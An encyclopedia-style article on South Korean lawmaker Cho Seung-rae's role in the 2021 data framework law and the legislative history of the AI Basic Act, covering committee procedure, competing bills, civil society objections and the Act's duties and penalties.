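# Cho Seung-rae and South Korea's AI industry and trust legislation

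## Who Cho Seung-rae is and how a bill becomes law in South Korea

Cho Seung-rae (조승래) is a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly, South Korea's single-chamber parliament. He represents Yuseong-gap, a constituency in Daejeon's Yuseong district. He took part in the AI legislation of the 21st Assembly (2020–2024), which lapsed, and introduced his own AI bill in the 22nd, which opened in 2024. The second round of bills produced the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust, or AI Basic Act. The Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. English-language sources also spell his name Jo Seung-rae or Cho Seoung-lae. Jo In-cheol (조인철), a member from Gwangju who sponsored a separate AI industry and trust bill, is a different person.

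### Career and offices

Cho is in his third term, according to Asia Economy's *Cho Seungrae Appointed as Secretary-General of the Democratic Party of Korea*. National Assembly terms last four years, so if his were consecutive, he was first elected in 2016.

In the 21st Assembly he sat on the Science and ICT Committee, which covers science, ICT, broadcasting and communications and reviews AI bills. By June 2021 he was speaking there for the Democratic Party, then the ruling party. In *Orbiting Science Committee... Jo Seung-rae "Opposition ignores citizens pleading for help"*, Cha calls him the ruling party's "floor leader", which seems to be a translation of *gansa* (간사), the member who settles the committee's timetable with the chair and the other side. That October Asia Economy photographed him at the committee's audit of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which now administers the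 AI Basic Act.

Most of his known posts since 2024 have been in the party. He became chief spokesperson in August 2024, when Lee Jae-myung led the party, and held the job through the presidential election of June 2025. After Lee won, Cho spoke for the National Policy Planning Committee. On 3 August 2025, ten months before local elections, he became the party's secretary-general, who manages its affairs. He resigned on 24 June 2026, after those elections. *Democratic Party's Cho Seung-rae steps down as secretary-general* (Kim, 2026) reports that some colleagues wanted him to stay until the party convention, and that he replied his role ended there.

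Cho returned to a parliamentary post six days later, on 30 June, when the Democratic Party nominated him to chair the Finance, Economy and Planning Committee and the Assembly voted on the party's eleven nominees. The iNews24 report *법사위원장 서영교…與, 상임위원장 11곳 선출 강행* (최, 2026) lists the nominees, including Song Ki-heon for the Science and ICT Committee. Cho still chaired the finance committee on 17 September 2026, when it adopted its hearing report on the nominee for deputy prime minister for the economy (뉴스토마토 [NewsTomato], *이형일 인사청문보고서 채택…이소영·홍지선은 '불발'*, 2026).

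No Assembly record or press report found so far shows which committee Cho sat on in 2024, the year that matters most for AI law, so his earlier seat on the Science and ICT Committee is not evidence that he reviewed the AI bills there. He was chief spokesperson when the AI Basic Act passed and secretary-general when it took effect, but neither party office comes with a committee seat. The Ministry of Government Legislation's (법제처) annual handbook, *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), places MSIT under the Science and ICT Committee and finance, budget, the national data agency and the central bank under Cho's current committee, so his current committee is not the one that reviews AI bills.

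Yuseong is home to much of the Daedeok research district, a cluster of research institutes, but Cho has said little to confirm that his interest in science policy comes from his voters there. The nearest remark dates from 12 June 2026, when Daejeon's Democratic members met the city's mayor-elect. Cho said the city had prepared badly for a period of energy, AI and digital transition and needed a large plan for local livelihoods and high-tech industry. *대전지역 국회의원들, "이장우 市政 철저 점검" 등 주문* (강, 2026) records no mention of Daedeok by Cho. Another Daejeon member, Hwang Jung-a, brought up the city's standing as a science capital. Cho's argument was about regional industry, and he made it more than five years after his first known bill in this field.

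### The data law of 2021

That bill was the Data Framework Bill (데이터 기본법안), which Cho introduced on 8 December 2020 as lead sponsor, the member under whose name a bill goes in. When the law was finished, an MSIT press release described Cho's bill as the base text into which the Assembly merged two similar bills by Heo Eun-a and Lee Young (과학기술정보통신부, *데이터 산업 전반, 본격 육성한다! 데이터 경제를 활짝 여는 '데이터 기본법' 제정*, 2021). The law's full title is the Framework Act on Promotion of the Data Industry and Facilitation of Data Use.

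Most of the Act is about promoting the data industry. The government must write a basic plan for the industry every three years, which a new National Data Policy Committee under the prime minister reviews and finalises. Companies had asked for such a body because nobody had been in charge of both public and private data policy. Firms that trade data or analyse it for others must notify MSIT, which may then give them money and technical help. The ministry gives the example of a consultancy that analyses clients' data to advise them on sales. After notifying, it gets access to support programmes and to information about other notified firms, which helps it find partners.

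The Act also creates the occupation of registered data broker (데이터거래사), who advises on and arranges data deals. It provides for agencies that estimate the value of datasets and others that certify their quality. Small firms get priority for government support. Shin & Kim's *｢데이터 산업진흥 및 이용촉진에 관한 기본법｣ 제정* (2021) also describes a provision for secure zones where users can analyse data that is not open to the public. The government may ask public bodies and private corporations to supply data for these zones.

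The regulatory part is narrower. Article 12 defines a "data asset" as data with economic value that someone has produced by investing substantial labour or money. Nobody may take, use or disclose such an asset without permission in ways that violate fair commercial practice, or remove its technical protection. Disputes can go to a mediation committee before they go to court. MSIT gave the example of a financial data company and a telecoms data company that combine their data into a valuable new dataset. If the financial company sells the dataset without the telecoms company's consent, the telecoms company can ask the committee to mediate.

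So the Act's main prohibition protects data producers from other businesses. According to the ministry's article-by-article summary, data traders have to file a notification but need no licence, and there are no separate duties towards the people the data describe. Korea regulated personal information through other statutes, including the "Three Data Laws" that had taken effect in August 2020. As a model of industry legislation, the Act consists of a plan, a high-level committee, a list of subsidies and services, and a few rules meant to make the market work.

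The data industry supported the bill. In June 2021 the Korea Data Industry Association published an appeal for its quick passage, ETNews reported, and the association welcomed the law after the Cabinet approved it in October. MSIT, describing its own policy, called it the first framework law in the world to cover the promotion of the whole data industry. The ministry collected reactions at a meeting of officials, public agencies, trade associations, academic societies and data companies, but the list of participants included no consumer or privacy group. Shin & Kim's *정부, 2026년 하반기 경제성장전략 발표* (2026) notes that the government now plans to enact a National Data Framework Act in the second half of 2026.

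### The path of a bill

A member's bill needs a text, a statement of reasons and the signatures of at least ten members, including the sponsor. If several members sponsor it together, they name one lead sponsor, though a group from different parliamentary blocs may name up to three. The sponsor's name goes into the bill's subtitle, which is why Korean newspapers speak of "Cho Seung-rae's bill". Cho may have written it himself, but the legislation ministry (법제처) says that a member's bill can also be drafted by a government department or third party, brought to a willing member by an outside organisation, or written by a political party's policy staff. Members can also call on the Assembly's legal drafting office.

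The Speaker reports the bill to the plenary, the sitting of all members, and refers it to the standing committee that covers its subject. For an entirely new statute, the committee gives public notice for at least 15 days and normally waits 20 days after referral before considering the bill. The sponsor then explains the bill, one of the committee's professional advisers reports on its merits and problems, and the members hold a general debate. The committee must also hold a public hearing on a new statute, unless it votes to skip the hearing.

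The bill then goes to the bill subcommittee, a small group within the committee that reviews bills clause by clause. It can amend a bill, write a replacement, demand papers from the government and call witnesses. It can also hold up a bill by not meeting. Cho's data bill was waiting at this stage in June 2021, when a party dispute over the broadcaster TBS had brought the committee to a standstill. Cha reported that Cho complained the two sides had already resolved the issues in the bill.

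When several bills deal with one subject, the committee usually writes a single text to replace them all, called a committee alternative (대안). The full committee then votes on it. A majority of members must be present, and a majority of those present must agree. This vote usually decides the outcome, because the plenary rarely objects to what a standing committee has approved. The full committee passed the merged data bill on 14 September 2021.

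From there a bill goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks that it fits the Constitution and other statutes, that its clauses don't contradict each other, and that its wording is sound. When the data bill reached this point, Cha's *One Year After the Three Data Laws* reported agreement between the parties on promoting the industry and hopes of quick passage. The committee may not reopen the bill's policy, a limit the Assembly wrote into the National Assembly Act that same month. If it holds a bill for 60 days without good reason, the subject committee can ask the Speaker to send the bill to the plenary. Bills stalled by party disputes can also be fast-tracked by a three-fifths vote. The subject committee then has 180 days and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee has 90 before the bill moves on automatically.

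In the plenary, the committee chair reports on the bill, members may question and debate it, and the Assembly votes. The Assembly passed the data law on 28 September 2021, according to both the ministry's release and Jeon's *Mandatory 'Data Basic Plan Establishment' Law Passed by National Assembly*. Shin & Kim gives 21 September, which looks like a mistake. After a bill passes, the Assembly sends the text to the government, and the president has 15 days to promulgate it (publish it as law). The Cabinet approved the data law on 12 October, and it was promulgated on 19 October. The Act took effect on 20 April 2022, which gave MSIT six months to write the detailed rules.

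Under Article 51 of the Constitution, a bill carries over from one session to the next but dies when the members' four-year term expires. This happens without a vote and implies no judgment on the bill. To revive the proposal, a member of the next Assembly has to introduce a new bill and collect ten signatures again, as happened with AI legislation after the 21st Assembly ended in May 2024.

### Credit for a merged law

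The committee alternative is efficient, but it makes a law's authorship hard to trace. 법제처 gives the example of four pending bills to amend the Road Traffic Act, one from the government and three from members. The committee combines them into one new bill, discards all four originals, and lists its chair as the proposer. Committees seldom reject bills outright, and most of the bills they discard are replaced by an alternative that is already prepared.

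A member's legislative record therefore needs careful reading. If a bill is marked "discarded", most of it may now be law, or only a phrase, or the committee may have simply grouped it with other bills on the same subject. In any of these cases, the member can truthfully say that the committee's alternative reflected his bill. The enacted law is traced to a proposal in the name of the committee chair, who may not have written any of it.

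Cho's data law is about as strong a case for crediting one legislator as this system produces. The date of his bill is known, and the responsible ministry, MSIT, has said in writing that it was the central one of three. But MSIT did not say who contributed which articles. The ban on misusing data assets might have been in Cho's text from the start, or in Heo's or Lee's, or the subcommittee might have written it. Finding out would require comparing all three bills with the final Act, then checking the subcommittee's minutes to see who asked for which change. A match would still show only that a clause was in Cho's bill before it was in the law. If a ministry or trade body had supplied the draft, the idea would be theirs, and the same draft could have reached more than one member.

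Comparing the texts of bills also misses work that doesn't show up in them. In June 2021 Cho used his position on the committee to press publicly for the subcommittee to meet, because the data bill could not advance until it did. It is hard to say how much this pressure mattered, since the opposition had two data bills of its own pending and its own reasons to want a law.

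## The AI industry and trust bill that lapsed in the 21st Assembly

Members of the 21st Assembly introduced thirteen bills devoted to AI between July 2020 and August 2023. The National Assembly Library's *초거대 AI 한눈에 보기* (2023), a fact book on large AI models, lists them with their lead sponsors. Nine were general AI bills and went to the Science and ICT Committee. The other four dealt with AI education, a specialised university or industrial clusters, and went to other committees. In February 2023, the Science and ICT Committee's bill subcommittee merged seven of the nine general bills into a single AI industry and trust bill.

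| Introduced | Lead sponsor | Main provisions | Merged in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2020 | Lee Sang-min | National plan, AI policy committee, help for start-ups | Yes |
| 3 September 2020 | Yang Hyang-ja | Tax cuts for AI companies, special zones, a duty to prevent bias and rights violations | Yes |
| 29 October 2020 | Min Hyung-bae | National and local AI committees and plans, public funding | Yes |
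| 1 July 2021 | Jung Pil-mo | Ethical principles, duties to give notice of sensitive uses of AI and to report them | Yes |
| 19 July 2021 | Lee Yong-bin | National plan every three years, protection for developers' algorithms and data | Yes |
| 24 November 2021 | Yoon Young-chan | Review committee for high-risk AI, protection of users, mediation of disputes | Yes |
| 7 December 2022 | Yoon Doo-hyun | National plan, national AI centre, prior notice of high-risk AI | Yes |
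| 28 February 2023 | Hwang Hee | Duties for businesses, protection from high-risk AI, mediation of disputes | No, introduced later |
| 8 August 2023 | Ahn Cheol-soo | Separate rules for prohibited, high-risk and low-risk AI | No, introduced later |

Cho was not the lead sponsor of any of the thirteen bills or of the twelve AI-related amendments to existing laws that the fact book also lists. He may have co-signed some of them, but the National Assembly Library gives only the lead sponsor's name and the number of signatories. Lee Yong-bin's bill had 31.

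The 2020 bills mostly aimed to promote the industry, although Yang's included a duty to prevent discrimination. Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot launched in December 2020, then caused a scandal by producing hate speech about women, disabled people and other groups. From July 2021, several sponsors added rules for risky uses.

### The merged text

The subcommittee approved the merged text on 14 February 2023, but the AI bill never reached a vote of the full committee. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, attributes the February vote to the full committee. The library's fact book and SPC's *AI 규제법 도입에 따른 국제사회의 동향*, a 2023 report from a software copyright association, both place it in the subcommittee.

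Yoon Doo-hyun's bill may have been the base for the merged bill. A June 2023 summary by the law firm Shin & Kim lists the merged bill's title with the number of Yoon's bill, and later press coverage dates the proposal to December 2022, when Yoon introduced his. But the phrase "establishing a foundation for trust" in the merged bill's title comes from the title of Jung Pil-mo's 2021 bill. The AI Basic Act has the phrase too.

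The bill's main attraction for industry was the principle of "permit first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제). Companies would have been able to develop AI and release AI services without prior approval, and the government would have restricted them only if problems arose. The bill also provided for a national plan and an AI committee to guide development.

High-risk AI was the exception. According to Digital Policy Alert, the criteria for this category included safety and how directly a system affected people. The bill required suppliers of such systems to give advance notice of them and take measures to make them trustworthy, according to Shin & Kim, whose account does not specify the measures. The bill also contained ethical principles for AI in general.

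Some of the stronger proposals in the original bills seem to have been dropped. Jung wanted companies to report sensitive uses of AI as well as give notice of them, and Yoon Young-chan proposed a review committee for high-risk systems and another body to mediate disputes. None of these appears in either summary of the merged text.

### "Permit first, regulate later"

In an article for the Association for Progressive Communications, Byoung-il Oh, president of the Korean digital rights group Jinbonet, traces the bill's principle to the government's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence of December 2019. That strategy treated AI as an economic opportunity and relied on companies to regulate themselves with the help of an ethical code. MSIT published voluntary ethical standards a year later and a voluntary self-assessment checklist in 2022.

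MSIT cited competition as its reason for putting the principle into law. Shin & Kim explained that, with the United States and China ahead, the government feared a law built around regulation would threaten the country's "AI sovereignty". The ministry gave a similar reason for leaving out penalties, saying that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry", according to the *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit*, which six organisations issued on 20 May 2024.

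According to Oh, his opponents in industry and their supporters in the press and universities went further, arguing that the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind and that Korea had no need to hurry. Naver and Kakao, Korea's own technology giants, were building large models, and by Oh's account public opinion strongly favoured helping them. He adds that his opponents had argued the same way against privacy rules and the regulation of big technology companies.

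Civil society groups wanted a different AI law. In May 2021, 120 organisations called for a national supervisor, transparency, risk assessment and a way for people harmed by AI to obtain redress. They objected that the merged bill would leave the public to discover AI's harms. In the 2024 statement, six organisations also accused MSIT of contradicting itself by saying it wanted to stop abuses such as deepfakes while defending a bill with no penalties.

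Korea's experience supported both sides of the argument. The privacy regulator had penalised Lee Luda's developer under the existing data protection law. The Fair Trade Commission had fined Naver for manipulating its shopping search, and Kakao for steering taxi requests to its own drivers. Regulators could evidently act after the event without an AI law, at least where an older statute applied. But no such statute covered recruitment software. Employers were using AI to screen applicants, and nobody had to check the data for bias or keep the records that would allow a rejected applicant to trace a fault. It is hard to "regulate later" if no one has kept the evidence. Oh also had reason to distrust MSIT, the ministry that would run the system. He writes that MSIT and the Ministry of Justice had given a private company face data on 170 million Koreans and foreigners, without their consent,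 for an airport immigration project.

Oh exaggerates when he says that the bill did not oblige providers to control risk. The law firm's summary lists two such obligations, prior notice and measures to ensure trustworthiness. His complaint about enforcement is much stronger, because the ministry itself acknowledged that the bill had no penalties.

The National Human Rights Commission had taken a position before the merger. *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* (Park, June 2020) reported its view on an industry promotion bill from the previous Assembly. The commission warned that AI could bring discrimination and surveillance, and said that a promotion law should contain human rights protections. In its 2022 guidelines, it asked for human rights impact assessments, a duty to explain AI decisions and rules graded by risk. Impact assessments are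 most useful before a system goes into service, so they are hard to reconcile with a rule of acting only after something has gone wrong.

There was room for a compromise. In June 2023 Ko Hak-soo, the chair of the privacy regulator, proposed broad principles instead of detailed rules, with stricter regulation where the risk was greater. The judge Lee Sook-yeon, whose views the National Assembly Library summarised that year, wanted rules set in advance for AI in the public sector. No source found so far documents what changes MSIT offered to meet the objections, though its defence of the lack of penalties shows it had not conceded that point by May 2024.

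### Cho and the committee

The press reports and subcommittee minutes found so far do not show what post Cho held on the committee in February 2023, what he said about the merged bill, if anything, or how he voted or negotiated. The best evidence of how he worked on the committee is from June 2021, when he led the ruling party's side in the dispute that delayed his data bill.

The People Power Party, then in opposition, wanted the committee to request a state audit of TBS, a broadcaster funded by the city of Seoul. The Democratic Party refused to put the request forward. On 16 June opposition members brought placards to a committee meeting and walked out partway through. The subcommittee on communications and broadcasting bills, chaired by Cho's counterpart Park Sung-joong, then stopped meeting.

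Cho responded in a public statement on 21 June that the Assembly had no grounds for requesting the audit and that even Seoul's mayor, Oh Se-hoon, had refused one. He said complaints about biased programmes belonged with the broadcasting regulator, and he accused the opposition of ignoring people who were begging for help. His party filed a formal request for the subcommittee to meet.

His main example was a bill to stop Google from forcing app developers to use its payment system, on which it planned to charge a 30% commission. Publishers expected e-book prices to rise by as much as 40%. The other bill he named was his own data law. Lee Sang-min, Yang and Min had already introduced their AI bills, which the same subcommittee merged in 2023, but Cha's report of the statement does not mention AI legislation.

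This is also mainly Cho's version of events. The report includes little of the opposition's case for the audit, and the ruling party's refusal to table the request contributed to the deadlock. Still, because one committee had such mixed responsibilities, a dispute about a radio and television station could cause delays for app developers and data companies.

### Why the bill stalled

The merged text had fifteen months left after the subcommittee's vote. Politicians and journalists have since offered several reasons why that was not enough.

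One explanation is the dispute over the principle itself. Asia Economy's August 2024 interview *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'* says in its introduction that the bill failed to reach consensus because of controversies such as this one. (The English version calls the principle "prior permission and post-regulation", which sounds like nearly the opposite.) Kwon did not say this himself. He said that industry accepted some regulation in the public interest and that people disagreed about how much. He thought having no rules was a greater risk than delay over small differences, and he wanted the ruling party to take responsibility for essential laws despite the worsening conflict between the parties.

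The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The principle did not stop the subcommittee from approving the text, but competing proposals soon followed. Hwang Hee introduced his liability bill two weeks later. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023), a translation, shows that even this bill began by describing AI as a matter of national survival, so Hwang was not indifferent to the industry's concerns. That August, Ahn Cheol-soo, from the other main party, proposed banning some kinds of AI outright. By November, civil society groups were discussing their own draft, and the merged bill had not moved since the subcommittee approved it. However, there is no record of a committee member holding up the bill because of the principle, and its best-documented opponents had no vote.

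In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party* (2026), Ahn blamed political disputes over broadcasting and communications for slowing the committee down, and said Korea could otherwise have passed a general AI law before the European Union did. He now wants the Assembly to split the committee into one for science and technology and one for broadcasting.

The TBS dispute shows that the problem Ahn describes was real, but it came twenty months before the merger and was fairly short. The full committee passed Cho's data bill less than three months after he complained. Broadcasting could explain the AI bill's failure only if there were longer or repeated stoppages in 2023 and early 2024, and Ahn gives no dates. His memory of the period is also unreliable on one point that flatters him. He says he was the first to sponsor a comprehensive AI bill in the 21st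 Assembly, but his was the last of nine, introduced three years after Lee Sang-min's and six months after the merger.

The bill stalled through most of 2023, probably because members disagreed over its text. Disputes over broadcasting may have made it harder to find time to settle that disagreement. The April 2024 general election can explain only the end of the delay, since campaigning leaves members little time for committee work. Writing before the vote, Oh already thought the outgoing Assembly was unlikely to discuss the AI bills fully.

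Even after the election, there was still speculation in May 2024 that the parties might reach an agreement in the Assembly's last weeks, according to Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, published in November 2024. If it was well founded, the two sides were close enough that a few more months might have produced a law. The term ended on 29 May without one, and the merged bill lapsed, as did Hwang's and Ahn's. Members of the next Assembly introduced the nineteen bills that became the AI Basic Act. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists Cho's as one of only two with sponsors from both sides.

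## Cho's 2024 bill and the passage of the AI Basic Act

Cho introduced his AI bill on 18 November 2024, when more than a dozen other AI bills were already before the 22nd Assembly. Its Korean title, 인공지능의 안전 및 신뢰 기반 조성에 관한 법률안, means roughly the Bill on Creating a Foundation for AI Safety and Trust. Cho and Lee In-seon of the then-governing People Power Party were its joint lead sponsors. Eleven members signed it, one more than the minimum, and it went to the Science and ICT Committee.

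### A late bill about safety

According to a weekly legislative digest by Shin & Kim (2024), the sponsors wrote that AI was spreading through transport, medicine and welfare and being applied to hard scientific problems. They expected it to improve people's lives and make the country more competitive, but noted concern about the risks of developing and using it. They therefore wanted a system of rules for AI that could seriously affect people's health, safety, or rights and duties.

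Neither the title of Cho's bill nor its stated reasons mention promoting the AI industry, which is unusual. On the same day, Jeong Hee-yong of the People Power Party introduced a bill to have the state foster AI as a strategic industry, objecting that each ministry was preparing its own policy. Shin & Kim's digest for the previous week lists three more AI bills, by Lee Hae-min, Chung Dong-young and Choi Min-hee, all with "AI industry" in their titles. Cho's earlier data law had consisted mostly of industry support. Jo In-cheol introduced the bill that promised to foster the AI industry and secure trust in AI.

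No source found so far gives the bill number, the clauses or the names of the other nine signers of Cho's bill, so it cannot yet be compared with the Act clause by clause. The bill may have contained subsidies that the short statement of reasons left out.

After the Act passed, Shin & Kim sorted the nineteen merged bills by party. Five came from the ruling party, twelve from the opposition and two from both sides, with Cho and Lee In-seon listed for both joint bills. This classification reflects only the lead sponsors. The two parties had not necessarily endorsed the text, and the nine unnamed signers could all have belonged to one party. Only one of the two joint bills has been found. The other may have been a companion bill, perhaps on industry support, or the firm may have miscounted.

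The timing limits how much Cho's bill could have shaped the law. He introduced it on 18 November, long after the committee had most of its material, and the committee approved the merged text by 26 November, without the usual 20-day wait. A bill that Sung Il-jong introduced on 20 November is not among the nineteen that were merged, so Cho's bill came close to missing the merger. He could still have influenced particular clauses in the last days of drafting, or worked on the text before introducing his own bill.

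### The bills before Cho's

The Assembly held a public hearing on an AI law on 25 September, almost eight weeks before Cho introduced his bill, according to Lee & Ko's *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024). The law firm counted eleven AI bills by 28 October and found that they had much the same basic structure as the bills that had lapsed in May.

Several bills shared much of their text. Eight of the eleven listed similar high-risk fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, police use of biometric data, hiring and lending. The same eight gave businesses in those fields similar duties. Jinbonet and three other civil society groups compared the bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion they submitted on 31 October.

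The groups objected that the bills did not make clear who was responsible for what, such as whether a hospital that uses AI to diagnose patients would be a business with duties or a user with protections. The patient, who never operates the system, might count as neither. The groups also argued that the law should regulate systems that actually carry a high risk, rather than treat a system as dangerous just because it is used in a dangerous field. But they thought the list of fields was too short, because it left out education, immigration, elections and emotion recognition, among others.

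The groups' main complaint was that none of the eleven bills punished businesses for neglecting their duties on high-risk AI. According to the groups, MSIT said AI was still at an early stage and penalties needed social consensus. They asked whether the other provisions didn't need consensus too. They also wanted an independent regulator, because every bill put MSIT in charge and they thought the ministry cared mainly about industry.

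To show that the harm had already begun, they cited a bank that dismissed 240 call-centre workers after introducing AI customer service, and an industrial robot that mistook a worker for a box and crushed him to death. None of their proposed duties would have saved the call-centre jobs. The robot accident fits their case better, because they wanted developers to keep logs that investigators could use to find the cause.

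Two of the eleven bills still contained "permit first, regulate later", and the groups noted that the previous Assembly had deleted the clause after civil society objected to it. So before the old bill lapsed, its supporters had given up the principle that opponents disliked most.

### What the committee kept and changed

The table compares the October bills with the Act. It draws on the groups and Lee & Ko for the bills. For the Act, it uses Shin & Kim's summary and the official list of article headings from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025).

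| Subject | Bills pending in October 2024 | AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| National AI committee | Under the president in five bills, under the prime minister in five | Chaired by the president, with a majority from outside government |
| AI safety institute | In two bills, by Ahn Cheol-soo and Jeong Jeom-sig | Yes |
| Banned uses of AI | Only in Kwon Chil-seung's | None |
| Duties for risky AI | Similar list in eight bills | Much the same list |
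| Notice and labelling of generative AI | In six bills | Yes |
| Safety duties above a computing threshold | Only in Jeong Jeom-sig's, for generative AI | Yes, for AI in general |
| Assessment of effects on basic rights | Only in Lee Hoon-ki's, as a duty to try | A duty to try |
| Right to object to or refuse high-risk AI | Only in Hwang Hee's | No separate article |
| Emergency stop function | Only in Jo In-cheol's | No separate article |
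| "Permit first, regulate later" | In two bills | No separate article |
| Penalties for breaching duties on risky AI | None | Fines, mostly after a warning |

Jeong Jeom-sig's bill is the best candidate for the Act's base text. The Act's Korean title is Jeong's title with the word for "basic" added, and his was the only October bill with the computing threshold. His list of duties for high-risk AI also appears in the Act almost item for item, although seven other bills had similar lists.

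Cho's known words can be compared with the Act only in how they describe dangerous AI. Cho and Lee wrote of AI that could seriously affect "health or safety" and "rights and duties". The Act refers to life, physical safety and basic rights, wording that Lee & Ko had already found in most of the October bills. "Rights and duties" is arguably wider than basic rights, because refusing someone a loan affects their legal position even if it violates no basic right. But the October bills also used "rights and duties" when they listed hiring and lending as high-risk fields. If Cho's clauses did resemble the Act's, his bill could have drawn on the same existing wording as the October bills.

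### What the Act requires

Most of the Act aims to build up the industry. MSIT must write a national plan every three years. The government is to support research, technical standards, small firms, start-ups, training for specialists and expansion abroad, and to designate AI clusters. Other articles cover the supply of training data and the construction of data centres. The Act also provides for an industry association, which the civil society groups had feared would become a publicly funded lobby.

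The government had already launched the national committee on 26 September, with the president as chair, and the Act gave it a statutory basis.

The Act's rules for business distinguish companies that develop and supply AI from companies that use it to provide a product or service, as three of the October bills had done. This distinction makes responsibility easier to assign, but it doesn't settle the position of a patient who is affected by a hospital's AI system without operating it.

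An AI system is high-impact if it belongs to one of the fields listed in the Act and could seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. The second condition partly addresses the objection that not every system in a risky field is risky. A business must check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and can ask the minister to decide.

A business whose AI counts as high-impact must manage the risks, prepare a way to explain the AI, protect users, keep humans in charge and document these measures. The explanation must include an overview of the training data. Someone rejected by a recruitment program would benefit from these rules if the program counted as high-impact. The documents must show what safety measures the company took, but Shin & Kim's summary mentions no duty to log individual decisions, so a fault in one case might remain hard to trace.

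Companies that use high-impact AI must also "make efforts" to have its effects on basic rights assessed beforehand. The Human Rights Commission had wanted the assessment to be compulsory. The Act instead encourages it by requiring public bodies that buy high-impact products to give priority to those that have been assessed.

The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces text, sound, images, video or other material by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. A company that offers a generative or high-impact service must tell users beforehand that the service runs on AI. Generative output must also carry a label, and deepfakes must carry a notice or label that makes clear they are artificial.

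The Act requires operators of AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor the system, and send the results to MSIT. It leaves the amount to the enforcement decree. Jeong's bill had limited this duty to generative AI. The civil society groups objected that the same general-purpose models could also make predictions and decisions, and the final text does not have that limit. It is not known whether their objection caused the change.

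Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint an agent in Korea to submit their safety results, apply for rulings on whether a system is high-impact, and help them carry out the duties that follow.

### How enforcement works

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. A company can incur it directly only by failing to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI or, if it is foreign, by failing to appoint an agent.

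For most other duties, a company faces a fine only if it disobeys an order from MSIT. For example, if a company tells its customers that its image generator uses AI but does not label the pictures, the minister may investigate if the ministry suspects a violation or someone complains. The minister can then order the company to stop or correct the violation. The same process applies to the duties on high-impact AI and very large systems.

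The lapsed bill had no penalties, and those in the AI Basic Act are still light. The European Union can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover for using a banned form of AI, although Korea has no such bans. For a large company, a public order from the ministry would probably matter more than the fine.

### From committee to plenary

The policy chiefs of the two main parties agreed on 13 November to move the legislation forward, five days before Cho and Lee introduced their bill. The committee alternative merged their bill with others, so the bill subcommittee must have finished it between 18 and 26 November.

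*South Korea's basic law on AI moves closer to final approval* (Yoo, 2024) reported on 26 November that the committee had approved the text unanimously. The details were not yet public, and Yoo expected the law to leave out powerful foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. However, the Act as passed covered at least part of what these models do, because it applies to generative AI, which includes chatbots that write text. Whether the extra safety duties also apply depends on the computing threshold.

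The vote suggests that the parties had settled their main differences, but it is not firm evidence of Cho's own position, since he may not have been on the committee. Although he was the Democratic Party's chief spokesperson throughout the bill's passage, no statement by him from that period about the bill or the merger has been found.

The Legislation and Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 17 December, according to DataGuidance's *South Korea* (2024). Its members agreed that the law should pass quickly, but the Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reports that they disagreed about the law's scope, copyright in the data used for AI, and MSIT's power to investigate companies.

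The bill had largely avoided copyright. The Act requires the government to promote the supply of training data but has no article on who owns it. Some of the October bills would have left the question to copyright law by giving it precedence over the AI law. The civil society groups wanted companies to publish an overview of their training data, because authors cannot object to the use of their work if they don't know about it. The explanation duty in the Act includes such an overview, but only for high-impact AI, so it would not help an author whose books were used to train an ordinary chatbot.

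The ministry answered that the Assembly could pass follow-up legislation. This was a reasonable argument against delaying the whole law, especially as companies would have a year to prepare before it took effect. The argument was weaker on copyright, because the ministry was asking members to accept support for training data immediately and wait for any protection for authors.

The Asia Business Daily reports that the investigation power was added in the committee alternative, so members had less time to examine it than the parts that came from the original bills. A complaint is enough to start an investigation, which gave companies reason to worry about how often MSIT would use the power. Without it, however, the labelling and safety duties would have had almost no force. Three of the October bills would have let the minister recommend compliance, and the civil society groups had already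 pointed out that a recommendation achieves little without a penalty.

The plenary passed the Act on 26 December. The accounts found so far don't include the vote count or Cho's vote. MSIT's announcement that day presented the law in three parts: the national committee and safety institute, support for industry, and a foundation for trust in high-impact and generative AI. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Act No. 20676, but many of the thresholds and procedures still had to be written.

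## Putting the Act into force and amending it, 2025–2026

The reports found so far contain no statement, campaign pledge or amendment by Cho on the AI Basic Act after it became law in January 2025. They do not show how he voted when the Assembly amended the Act in December 2025. He was the Democratic Party's chief spokesperson during the 2025 presidential campaign, so he may have spoken about AI policy for the party.

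His party's record is clearer but inconsistent. In April 2025 a group of its members proposed delaying most of the duties on companies for three years. In December, with the party in government, MSIT refused to suspend those duties.

### The attempt to postpone the duties

Industry argued for delay before the Science and ICT Committee on 25 February 2025, a month after the government promulgated the Act. Park Seong-ho, chair of the Korea Internet Corporations Association, wanted support for industry to start first and the duties to follow after two or three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (2025). He said no other country had yet put such a law fully into effect, so enforcing the rules first could burden the whole industry.

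MSIT told the same hearing that Korean AI was 1.3 years behind American AI. That gap supported the argument for delay, but the survey behind the figure put Europe, which had passed its own AI law earlier, only one year behind the United States.

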